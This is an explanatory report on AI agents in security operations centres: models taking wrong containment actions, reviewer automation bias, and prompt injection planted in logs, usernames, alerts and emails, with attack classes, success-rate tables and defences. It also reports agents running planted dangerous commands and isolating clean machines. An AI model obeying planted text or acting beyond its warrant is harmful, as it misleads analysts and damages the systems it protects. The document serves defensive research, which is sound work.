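*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how often models act wrongly when they have full authority, using four models from late 2025 and 40 simulated incidents for each. The models had at most 15 steps per incident to query logs, read emails and alerts, isolate hosts, block domains and reset users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of incidents, the lowest rate, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%, the highest. Whenever the models acted, they also identified the real threat, so they took the wrong actions in addition to the right ones. They had checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of containment actions.

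Barnes describes Sonnet as partly calibrated and GPT-5.2 as uncalibrated, but Sonnet did better mainly because it acted less often. Sonnet took a containment action in 25 of the 40 incidents, while GPT-5.2 did so in all 40. Among the incidents in which each model acted, the difference is smaller, with at least one wrong action in 18 of 25 (72%) for Sonnet and 33 of 40 (82.5%) for GPT-5.2.

Every scenario contained instructions planted by an attacker. But no kind of planted text led the models to act on its content in more than a quarter of cases, so planted text probably doesn't explain most of the mistakes. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use those tools. There was also no comparison with human analysts, who might also isolate a few uncompromised machines if they had only 15 steps.

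### When to act before anyone has looked

For a single alert, a short calculation shows when acting at once costs less on average than waiting for review. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. C is the cost of the action if there is no attack, and L is the loss that acting now, instead of after review, averts if there is one. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper when

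(1 − p) × C < p × L

Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + L), and therefore

p > C / (C + L)

The figures in this example are invented. Mistakenly isolating an ordinary laptop at the payroll company costs $200 in lost work, and isolating it promptly during a real attack averts a $5,000 loss, so the threshold is 200 / 5,200, or about 4%. Mistakenly isolating the server that sends salary payments to the bank costs $100,000, and isolating it promptly during a real attack averts a $50,000 loss, so the threshold is 100,000 / 150,000, or about 67%.

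At exactly the 4% threshold, the company isolates about 25 clean laptops for every infected one. At $200 each, isolating the clean laptops costs $5,000, the same amount the company saves by isolating the infected one. Slankamenac suggests that leadership might accept one or two percent of automatic actions being false positives, which is far stricter than this calculation requires for laptops. However, the calculation assumes that the costs simply add up, which they don't if all 25 laptops belong to the finance department and are isolated on the same morning.

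L is the easiest figure to get wrong. It covers only the loss between now and the end of the review, so it depends on how quickly an analyst responds. If one responds within five minutes, the laptop's L might fall from $5,000 to $300, which would raise the threshold to 40%. The same alert could therefore justify automatic isolation at night but not during the day. L also has to be net of the disruption the action causes in a real attack, because isolating the payment server stops payments whether or not there is an intruder. If the $50,000 were the whole damage that isolation prevents, the company would lose $100,000 to save $50,000 even when an attack was certain, and should never isolate the server automatically.

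The probability has to be calibrated on past cases, meaning that about one in ten past alerts with a score of 10% turned out to be attacks. A "90% confident" that a language model writes in its summary does not meet this requirement.

### Why the threshold fails against an attacker

The calculation doesn't account for the fact that the attacker may have produced some of the evidence behind p. Past alerts show how often a pattern meant an attack when nobody was producing it on purpose. That frequency no longer applies once an intruder knows or guesses which pattern triggers a response.

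An intruder can lower the estimate. If a planted username makes the night login look like an announced test and the estimate drops from 80% to 50%, the rule works as designed and the payment server stays connected. The intruder only has to keep the estimate below 67%, which doesn't require convincing anyone that the login is harmless.

Pushing the estimate up can be just as useful to an attacker, because the SOC's own response then does the damage. The laptop threshold is low enough for weak evidence to cross it. Somebody who can forge events for 300 laptops can have all 300 isolated, which would cost $60,000 by the invented figures and probably much more if the company can't work that day. When events are forged, the estimate may even be correct that there is an attack, but the attack is on a different machine. So p should be the probability that this action on this target is right, which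 is harder to estimate than the probability that an attack is happening somewhere.

Basing the estimate only on records that the attacker cannot write and capping the number of automatic actions helps more than raising the thresholds, which makes the first kind of manipulation easier. For the most disruptive actions, the company could ignore the estimate and always ask a person. The threshold would then sort actions by how disruptive they are, and the model's score alone would no longer determine whether the payment server goes offline.

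### The dispute over bounded autonomy

Bounded autonomy means that a system acts alone within limits that people set beforehand. Much of the argument for it comes from vendors. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* is an opinion piece from Exaforce, which sells AI for SOCs. It argues that attackers use AI to move faster while alerts pile up, so a team that waits will leave alerts uninvestigated. It recommends starting with a system that only proposes actions, then letting it act on the kinds of alert it has a record of judging accurately. One Exaforce customer reportedly cut its average investigation time by 95%. Even if that is right, it only supports using AI to investigate, because a system with no authority to act could save the same time.

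Slankamenac says a company can automate the whole investigation and still have the response waiting for one person to approve it. He would rather have people set the policy and approve only the important decisions. He also points out that firewalls and prepared playbooks have acted without approval for years. These tools follow fixed rules that an engineer can read in advance, but a language model's choice is harder to predict.

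Some people who work in SOCs agree with the vendors. An analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues thought acting too late was a greater risk than a misclassification by the model, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chiefs in the study said that billions of alerts a day make automation essential.

The best recent evidence on attack speed comes from AISI's test of AI models against a well-defended simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours in the median run to gain administrative control of the research systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The network's computers had automated protection, but there was no SOC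 and nobody responded to the intrusion. The model's safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router gave it a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Ten minutes of waiting for an approval is short compared with 15 hours, but if a request arrives on Friday evening and waits until Monday, the approval comes far too late. So the test supports having somebody awake to approve requests, or letting the system act when nobody is, more than it supports removing the gates. But an intruder who has already reached the payroll server may need only minutes to copy the salary file. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that after the test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called for rapid response and the ability to isolate systems while critical services keep running. The Centre added that the result is no evidence that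 a model could evade a capable security team.

The case for approving every consequential action comes mostly from practitioners. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, one analyst called automated response too risky and doubted that it was feasible. A security engineer wanted an analyst to review every assessment and could not yet imagine fully automated handling. One security chief stressed that a SOC has no safe environment for trying things out, and no second chance after a breach. Another asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a mistake by the model, and said that a customer whose files are encrypted won't care about the technology and will want accountability.

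Bugal, although a vendor, partly agrees with this view. He says that autonomous functions close more than half of the cases Sophos handles for its customers, but that a person should be able to review, interrupt or redirect any action that could affect essential systems. He also recommends reviewing the system's completed investigations during its first 90 to 180 days.

Hardly anybody wants to require approval for each log query, and none of these vendors proposes letting a model restore a payment server by itself. People disagree about the actions in between. The analyst who would let a model lock accounts is right about most of them, but locking the payroll administrator's account on the night before payday should need approval. A list of exceptions can settle many such cases. It is harder to agree on what the approver contributes. Those who favor requiring approval assume that a person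 will notice when the model is wrong.

### Whether reviewers notice wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it makes people act on a system's incorrect advice and overlook problems the system fails to flag. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

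A study by Thurner and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows how people in SOCs think about which actions need a person's approval. The 25 participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to test them. In sessions averaging 79 minutes, they listed possible uses of language models on a digital whiteboard, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. Finally, the interviewer asked them to rate five risks: hallucinations, bias, model drift, over-reliance and data leakage. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews.

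Participants attributed overreliance on the model more to analysts' circumstances than to the technology. They said analysts under time pressure and heavy workloads accept its output as a shortcut, and that less experienced analysts trust it more than senior ones do. This is a problem because some participants thought only experts can reliably spot the model's errors, while others thought it helps junior analysts most. Participants also said analysts feel less personally accountable for a decision they share with an AI system. Requiring a named person to approve an action should counteract this, but it may only determine who is blamed if the action is wrong.

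A few participants admitted that they don't always check what the model writes. One manager predicted that people would skip review once because the tool had been working fine, then skip it again, until the model was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. An analyst feared a loss of skill, asking how many people can still read a conventional map, and expected that a SOC would eventually be unable to work without the model. If so, people would still approve actions, but they could not tell wrong proposals from right ones.

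These are opinions and forecasts. Participants may have made themselves sound more careful than they are, and the interviewers themselves had put over-reliance on the list. Most participants came from Western Europe. A SOC can use the study to learn why review might fail, but it didn't measure how often that happens.

An experiment by Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, comes closer to an answer. Bono works for Microsoft and was testing the company's agent for judging whether emails reported by employees are malicious. He had 167 professional analysts classify 25 emails each. A control group of 52 worked without AI, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing it. The agent had classified all of these emails correctly, so Bono falsified two verdicts in each analyst's queue, marking one malicious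 email "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious". Analysts who could see the agent's output also saw plausible reasons for the false verdicts.

The false "not malicious" verdict made analysts nearly three times as likely to miss an attack, even though Bono had told them that such verdicts were wrong about 5% of the time. Of the analysts who saw the verdict, 46% missed the attack, while 17% of the control group missed the same kind of email.

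False "malicious" verdicts had a smaller effect, if any. Of the analysts who saw one, 54% wrongly agreed and let the false alarm through, while 48% of the control group wrongly judged such emails malicious without the agent's help. The difference was not statistically significant, which Bono takes as a sign that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. But with only about fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an increase of 20 percentage points.

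Analysts who saw the agent's correct verdict recognised 86% of the harmless emails, compared with 65% in the control group. Bono concludes that the agent may as well close the emails it considers harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it anyway, and the product already works that way. This saves a lot of time, but it would miss every attack that the agent wrongly considers harmless. Analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54% of those attacks.

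Participants in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues mostly wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. Bono's results suggest this may be less safe than it sounds, because a model that raises more false alarms sends reviewers more unnecessary proposals, and reviewers in Bono's experiment rejected fewer than half of those. Judging an email from screenshots is different from approving the isolation of a server, though, and there is little evidence on approvals of that kind. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how different signals of a model's reliability affect analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of error has worse consequences than the other.

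### How many wrong actions get through

The number of wrong actions that pass review is the number of proposals, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong ones that the reviewer misses. If a SOC receives 200 proposals a day and 5% are wrong, it receives ten wrong proposals a day. The catch rates in the first three rows come from Bono's experiment, and the last is hypothetical.

| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Wrong actions per day | Per year |
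|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Analysts shown a false "malicious" verdict | 5.4 | about 1,970 |
| 54% | Analysts shown a false "not malicious" verdict | 4.6 | about 1,680 |
| 83% | Analysts without AI, on the same kind of malicious email | 1.7 | about 620 |
| 99% | Hypothetical | 0.1 | about 37 |

A proposal to isolate something usually follows a "malicious" verdict, so the 46% is probably the most applicable of these figures, though applying a figure for emails to containment is a guess. The harm from 5.4 wrong actions a day depends on which actions they are. If they are all laptop isolations, they cost $1,080 a day at the invented prices, and the SOC might reasonably decide that reviewing them isn't worth an analyst's time. But wrongly isolating the payment server just once costs as much as wrongly isolating 500 laptops.

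If a second approver is added and each reviewer independently misses 54% of the wrong proposals, only 29% get past both, or 2.9 a day. But two analysts who read the same persuasive summary are not independent, because it can mislead both of them. Their judgments would be closer to independent if one of them saw only the logs.

Asking for fewer approvals may help more, because it gives analysts longer to review each proposal. An analyst who handles 200 proposals in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. If evidence collection and laptop isolation run without approval and only 20 proposals remain, that rises to 24 minutes. The practitioners' complaints about time pressure suggest that the extra time would raise the catch rate, although Bono's experiment did not vary the time available. A closed action list removes some proposals before anyone reads them. Information-flow control can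 further reduce the number of approvals by tracking which data an outsider could have written and requiring approval only when an action depends on that data.

The order in which the analyst sees the evidence and the recommendation also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises older research in which people relied less on an AI system if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations could increase over-reliance, but they reduced it when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. An engineer interviewed by Thurner and colleagues had noticed that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. For the payment server, the SOAR could therefore show the analyst the login records first, ask which machine to isolate, if any, and only then display the recommender's proposal. This takes several minutes per proposal, so an analyst can do it for 20 proposals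 a day but not for 200.

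## Instructions planted in logs, alerts and emails

In Bono's experiment, analysts missed attacks because the researcher had falsified the AI's verdicts. An attacker can try to get the same result by planting text in the data the recommender reads, and planting it is unusually easy in a SOC. An attacker targeting an ordinary AI assistant has to put the text in a web page or document and hope that a user has the assistant read it. A SOC collects such text automatically, because investigators need the usernames, web requests and browser names that outsiders send. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a request that attacks a server can also carry the text meant to hide the attack.

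PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* notes that an attacker's text stays in the log even when a defence correctly blocks the request, and an AI agent may read it later. In cloud storage, whoever uploads or requests a file chooses its name, and *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that any system of this kind should assume that attackers write part of its telemetry. In a phishing email, the attacker writes everything, from the displayed sender to the names of the attachments. Alerts can also contain attackers' text, because many detection rules, though written by the SOC's own engineers, copy a username or web address into the alert's description.

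### How a username reaches the recommendation

Suppose the intruder at the payroll company has the administrator's password and plans to use it at 02:40. At 02:30, the intruder tries to log in, typing a sentence in the username field to claim that tonight's foreign logins are part of an announced test.

1. The portal finds no such account, refuses the login and writes the attempted username into its log.
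2. The server forwards the log line to the SIEM.
3. At 02:40, the intruder logs in with the stolen password, and the detection rule for unfamiliar foreign addresses raises an alert.
4. The recommender's software searches the SIEM for other recent activity on the server and finds the failed login.
5. The software copies the log line into the prompt.
6. The model generates its answer token by token, and everything in the prompt influences which token comes next. The planted sentence makes phrases like "authorised test" more likely, and with them a benign verdict.
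7. The SOAR case now mentions an authorised test. The night analyst can't tell from the summary that this information came from a username.

Planted text may not reach the AI system intact. The portal might cut off long usernames, or the search might return only the latest fifty lines. But length is less of an obstacle than documented limits suggest. Online documentation gives a limit of 20 characters for Windows usernames, but LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* reports that when a researcher tried to log in with 120 characters in the username field and 120 in the domain field, Windows recorded all 240.

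An attacker also doesn't need to know which fields end up in the logs. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that fills every field it can find with planted text and sends requests likely to cause errors, because applications tend to log errors in detail. In one run against a demonstration social network, 120 requests produced 29 log records containing the text. A hotel booking application was harder to attack because it logged only the requested web addresses. Spaces and punctuation in these addresses are replaced with codes, so the text often arrived garbled.

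A real SOC's pipeline has more stages than these demonstration applications. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Seymour therefore catalogues which attacker-written fields survive ingestion into a production SIEM, and tests whether text in them reaches and influences the agents that use the SIEM.

### Classes of planted text

| Class | What the text does |
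|---|---|
| Override | Orders the model to disregard its earlier instructions |
| False authority | Claims to come from someone the SOC trusts, such as its manager, and asks for a benign verdict |
| Forged structure | Imitates the markers around the data, so that the log seems to end and a verdict seems to follow |
| Disguise | Makes an order look like encoded or technical data, to get past filters |
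| Splitting | Spreads an order over several log entries that look harmless individually |
| False remedy | Gives a wrong explanation for an error and recommends a harmful fix |
| Cover story | Gives an innocent reason for suspicious activity |

A cover story contains no instruction, so it is false evidence. The other classes are prompt injection, although a false remedy also misleads the model about the facts. The sentence in the payroll company's log is a cover story. It would be false authority if it also claimed to come from the head of the SOC and asked the reader to close the alert.

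Filters that check one log entry at a time can have trouble detecting an attack split across several entries. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, 2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained planted text. Attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and those split across entries succeeded 76.4% of the time. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

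### Which planted text works on which task

Pandey and Bhujang's *Poisoning the Watchtower*, published in May 2026, tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on classifying a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. It combined each of these three tasks with four classes of planted text (override, false authority, forged structure and disguise) and four system designs, for a total of 48 conditions.

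Each condition used 200 artificial log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious ones recorded attacks such as password guessing and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts a database command into a web request. Pandey and Bhujang added the planted text to one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry.

The simplest system gave the model a role and a plain list of fields. The second used tags to mark where each field began and ended, and its prompt labeled the values as untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious keywords. The fourth used the tags without the filter and restricted the output to a few prepared answers.

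The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. For classification, this meant a benign label, and for recommendations, advice to do nothing or not to escalate. A summary counted as a success for the attacker if it followed the planted instruction, left out the attack or ended with an unjustified benign judgment. Two classes of planted text did most of the damage:

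| Planted text | Task | Plain list | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | Classify | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority | Summarise | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority | Recommend | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Forged structure | Classify | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Forged structure | Summarise | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Forged structure | Recommend | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

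Overrides never changed a classification under any defence. Their success rate reached 15% on summaries and 9% on recommendations. Disguised orders failed in all twelve of their conditions.

The average success rate across all tasks and classes of text fell from 26.6% with the plain list to 11.8% with restricted output, which Pandey and Bhujang call their strongest defence. These averages understate the risk to every system, because half of the attacks they include rarely succeeded even against the plain list. An attacker who used only false authority and forged structure would succeed in about 50% of attempts against the plain list and 23% against restricted output.

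Restricting the output also didn't work best for every task. When malicious entries used false authority, the system labeled 15% of them benign with tags, and 33% when it also restricted the output. With 120 entries per condition, the gap is probably not due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang explain that the restriction applies only after the model has read the false claim, which explains why it doesn't help but not why the result was worse. They also suggest that the false claim tips more decisions when the model must choose between two labels, but the permitted labels included "suspicious" as well as "benign" and "malicious".

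### Why summaries fare worst

To classify a log entry, a model makes one decision, and an obvious attack leaves little room for doubt. To summarize the entry, the model also has to choose which evidence to mention and how to express uncertainty, and planted text can influence each choice. A summary is also supposed to repeat what its source contains, so if a log entry seems to end with a benign verdict, the model may treat reporting it as part of the task. In Pandey and Bhujang's example, a web request contained an unmistakable SQL injection followed by a forged end of the log and a forged verdict. The model described the entry as routine application traffic.

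A SOC that checks only the labels would miss most of these summaries. When forged structure corrupted 96% of the summaries, Pandey and Bhujang counted none with an explicit benign label. Their count may be slightly off, since the example they print contains the word "benign". But a summary that misleads the analyst by leaving out the stolen login contains no word that a monitor could search for. At the payroll company, the monitor would have to check that the summary includes the 02:40 login from the alert.

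### Why older attack rates mislead

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator that imitates the model's answers without calling it, so that others could rerun the tests for free. They based its success rates on earlier studies. The simulator predicted that overrides would hide 92% of malicious entries from the model with the plain list, but they hid none. For forged structure in summaries, it predicted a 95% success rate against an actual 96%, but it underestimated how often this attack would still work with defences in place. Across conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured success was only 0.22 for classification, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations.

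The likely reason is that the earlier studies tested models that still obeyed overrides, and developers have since trained models to resist the best-known wording. Pandey and Bhujang's figures could become outdated in the same way. They tested a single model, already old when they published, on artificial logs, and the attacker had only one attempt and never saw the model's answer. The 68% and 96% figures may therefore not apply to the model in a SOC today. The finding that summaries are easier to manipulate than labels is more likely to hold, because the reasons for it don't depend on one model, but it needs testing on newer ones.

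Comparing averages between studies doesn't help much either. Karanjai and colleagues' average of 83.4% is about three times the 26.6% that Pandey and Bhujang measured, but the two studies used different models, planted text and attacker goals.

### A false cause with a harmful remedy

Pasquini and colleagues attacked AI agents for IT operations, which diagnose faults and propose or carry out repairs. The attacking program plants text and causes enough errors to set off an alert, which starts the agent. The planted text gives a plausible cause for the errors, such as an incompatible software version, and recommends a repair that would weaken the system. The repairs were to install software from a malicious source, return to a version with a known vulnerability, or loosen a security setting.

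Pasquini and colleagues tested all 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and the three repairs, five times each. In about 90% of the 180 trials, the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. Another language model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

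They then kept the harmful repair but replaced the false cause with ten common prompt-injection phrases, most of which told the model to ignore its instructions or play a role. None worked, even against the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as hostile in slightly more than half of the attempts. To obey such a phrase, an agent would have to abandon its task, whereas accepting a false cause and a repair would seem to complete it.

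Prompt injection detectors also mostly missed the false cause. Products from Microsoft and Meta missed every planted text, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15%. None of the detectors raised a false alarm.

Human review may help less than one would hope. In one demonstration, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, rather than taking it from the planted text, and added it to the false diagnosis. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might trust the rest of the diagnosis more.

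### Removing the text before the model reads it

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes the planted text from the logs before the agent reads them. Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the attacking program against the company's own applications, with a harmless marker word in place of the planted text. Every record that contains the marker has a field that outsiders can write to. For each kind of record, the software creates a template showing where this field is.

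From then on, AIOpsShield replaces whatever outsiders wrote in these fields with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one username caused forty errors. People can read the original text in the logs.

Setting up the defence for the three applications took 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. This follows from the design as long as the templates cover every field an outsider can write to. The defence does not stop text planted in a field that the setup missed or in another source, such as a wiki. The agent solved 17 of 36 diagnostic runs with the defence and 18 without it, but these are too few runs to rule out a moderate drop in performance.

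Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI systems in SOCs, which process the same kinds of data. The defence, AIOpsShield, would be harder to transfer. An agent looking for a misconfigured port doesn't need to know what visitors typed, but a SOC often needs that text as evidence. A database command in a web request shows that an attack took place, and AIOpsShield would remove it along with any planted instructions. The payroll company could safely replace the usernames in failed logins, because the number of attempts and their source usually matter more than the names. It couldn't do this with requested web addresses or the text of suspicious emails, so it would also need defences that let the model read hostile text.

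### Cover stories without an order

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested planted text that contained no instructions. He simulated a large company's network and had Google's Gemini models decide which alerts to close. Fixed instructions to classify an attack as benign caused the smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, to close only one additional case and had no effect on Gemini 4.

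Canale then used another language model as an attacker that adapted its attempts to the model's verdicts. It wrote text for fields an intruder controls, such as a program's file path or the written justification for an access request. Against flash-lite, it succeeded in 22% of cases at the first attempt and in 56% within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of cases at the first attempt, and three more attempts didn't help. The text that worked gave innocent explanations, for example that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Telling the model to treat every field as data doesn't protect against this, because the model can do so and still accept a false explanation.

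These percentages leave out the attacks that the models closed without being manipulated. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks by itself, and the attacker then got it to close about 15 of the remaining 27. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 by itself and about 4 more because of the cover stories. A SOC that measured only the effect of planted text would miss about half of the attacks that these models closed.

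Attackers can also plant cover stories in program files. *ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack that adds a false account of a malicious program's purpose to the file without changing what the program does. The false account misled leading models that were checking the file for malware, while planted instructions failed entirely.

Cover stories don't always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Thornton in which comments in program code saying that someone had already audited it did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. This may be because a model can examine the code itself, but can't tell from a login record whether the SOC announced a test. If so, giving the payroll recommender access to the SOC's test calendar would help more than another warning in its prompt.

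### When the model can run commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested what happens when a model that reads planted text can also run commands. Shah wrote 42 pieces of text for cloud logs and error reports. Thirty-two contained a harmful command, usually presented as the solution to an error, and ten were harmless. Eight models read each text five times, with a prompt that told them to investigate and fix problems. They had tools for running any command, but the test software intercepted the commands before they took effect.

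The first column of figures below shows how often the first dangerous command a model tried to run was exactly the planted one. The other columns show how often a model tried to run any dangerous command, after reading planted text and after reading the harmless logs.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
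| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but the planted text may still have affected it. It ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with planted text and in none with harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about equally often with and without planted text, so its 15.6% rate is weak evidence that the attack affected it. Llama also ran dangerous commands when there was no attack. Some of the harmless reports described repairs that engineers had already completed, to test whether a model would repeat them.

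Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have sent data to the attacker, but it ran the rest of the command, changing a setting on a production system. Official-sounding text worked better than obvious orders. GPT-4o didn't follow one openly marked override in any of five trials, but in all five it followed a command that cited an invented company procedure.

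Shah also told the models to report their findings without fixing anything. Llama still ran planted commands in 30% of trials, while the other models did so in less than 2%. This is a large improvement for one sentence in a prompt, but giving the models read-only access to the logs is more reliable because they then can't run commands at all.

Microsoft's filter flagged one of the 32 attacks and Google's flagged none, although both recognised the same text outside a log. The surrounding timestamps, service names and error codes apparently make planted text look ordinary.

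Shah did not test any product that companies use, and he identified dangerous commands by searching for patterns, which he calls brittle. He also considers his results an upper limit for agents with fewer tools, which would include the payroll recommender with its four actions.

### Demonstrations on real tools

SpiderLabs, LevelBlue's research team, showed that text planted in a browser's reported name, a remote login's username or a failed Windows login can change the details of a model's summary. In the Windows example, the researcher instructed the model to change the name of the computer that the login came from. The model named a payroll workstation instead, gave a false address for it and recommended investigating that address. An analyst who trusted the summary might isolate the wrong machine while the attack continued elsewhere.

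All three were plain orders, which had little success in the experiments by Canale and by Pasquini and colleagues. It may be easier to get a model to change one detail than to give up its task. But LevelBlue doesn't name the models and shows only successful answers, so the examples prove that the attack is possible but can't be used to estimate how often it works. The researcher reported the long usernames to Microsoft, which decided they didn't require an immediate fix.

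In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a 2026 Black Hat Asia talk, Nakajima attacked an AI agent connected to Velociraptor, a tool investigators use to collect evidence from computers and run commands on them. In the attack, an intruder who already controlled a Windows computer created a scheduled task and planted text in its settings. Part of the text imitated the end of Velociraptor's reply, so the instruction after it seemed to come from outside the data. Nakajima got the agent to report that it had found no threat, to flag a legitimate Windows task as suspicious, and to run commands that gave the intruder access to a second computer.

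He measured the first of these attacks in 800 trials with four models and four versions of the analyst's request:

| Analyst's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

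A small change in the analyst's wording could make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. Nakajima attributes the low rates in the first row to the fixed format. This seems to conflict with Pandey and Bhujang's result that restricting the output made false authority more effective. But his fixed-format request also told the model which steps to follow and which signs of an attack to look for, so the format may explain only part of the low rates. The planted instruction also demanded a particular sentence, and the format had no obvious place for it. Limiting the agent's permissions in Velociraptor prevented it from running the intruder's commands, but not from hiding evidence or blaming the wrong task.

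At DEF CON in August 2026, the security company Tenet presented an attack it calls GhostJacking. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet planted text in records kept by the widely used services Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. To plant text in Cloudflare's firewall log, Tenet only had to send a request that the firewall would block. A programming agent that later reviewed the log changed the website's address records, which would have sent visitors and email to the attacker.

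Tenet reports a 90% success rate, its own figure, for the Cloudflare attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The same model never ran a planted command in Shah's test. The two tests used different planted text, tools and instructions, so neither result can be used to correct the other. Together, they show that a low success rate for one set of attacks doesn't make a model safe against the next. Tenet also says at least 48 organisations had a Cloudflare setup that might be vulnerable, though this doesn't mean that anyone attacked them.

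In the Sentry demonstration, planted text passed from one AI agent to another. Sentry's own agent read a false error report and presented the attacker's remedy as its own finding. A programming agent then acted on that finding and ran malicious software. The same could happen in a SOC where one model summarises alerts and another recommends the response. The second model would not receive the original field containing the planted text.

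Researchers have also found flaws in finished products. Conference Intel's *Read Between The Logs* summarises a 2025 talk by Liv Matan of the security company Tenable about Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. An attacker could plant text in a browser's reported name, which reached the model when a defender asked it to explain the log entry. Google has fixed this flaw. PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk* describes a similar weakness in the open-source agent OpenClaw, which copied unfiltered text from connection requests into its logs. A later version cleans and shortens the text before logging it.

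### What has appeared in actual attacks

There is much less evidence from real attackers. Nakajima cites a malware sample, found by the security company Check Point, that contained text telling AI systems to ignore their instructions and report that they had detected no malware. So at least one malware author tried to deceive an AI analyst, but this doesn't show that the attempt worked. The text was an override, the kind that did worst in most of the experiments.

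The other cases are demonstrations. In a test, the security company Sygnia, which Nakajima also cites, hid comments in a script to make an AI summary leave out malicious activity. PointGuard AI says all the reported GhostJacking attacks took place in controlled laboratory conditions. An attacker could have used the flaws in Gemini Cloud Assist and OpenClaw, but neither report describes a victim.

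A successful attack would be hard to notice. In *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at DEF CON 34, Wilson reports that changing a single piece of evidence can reverse an AI agent's verdict while its reasoning remains coherent, so a wrongly closed alert looks correctly handled. Wilson recommends monitoring silent closures first, because false alarms at least bring an analyst to the case.

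The payroll company could begin by searching its stored logs for usernames and browser names that contain whole sentences. This would find crude attempts, including ones that failed, but would probably miss a cover story about a backup job. The company should therefore also have an analyst reinvestigate a random sample of the alerts the recommender labelled benign, using the original logs and without seeing the recommender's summary.

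## Defending the model against planted instructions

The payroll company can't stop strangers from typing sentences into its login form, so it has to limit what those sentences can do once they reach the recommender. Before the model reads the text, the company can mark it as data, remove it, or run it through a classifier that looks for attacks. It can choose a model trained to ignore instructions embedded in data. It can also track which of the model's proposals depend on untrusted text and hold those back.

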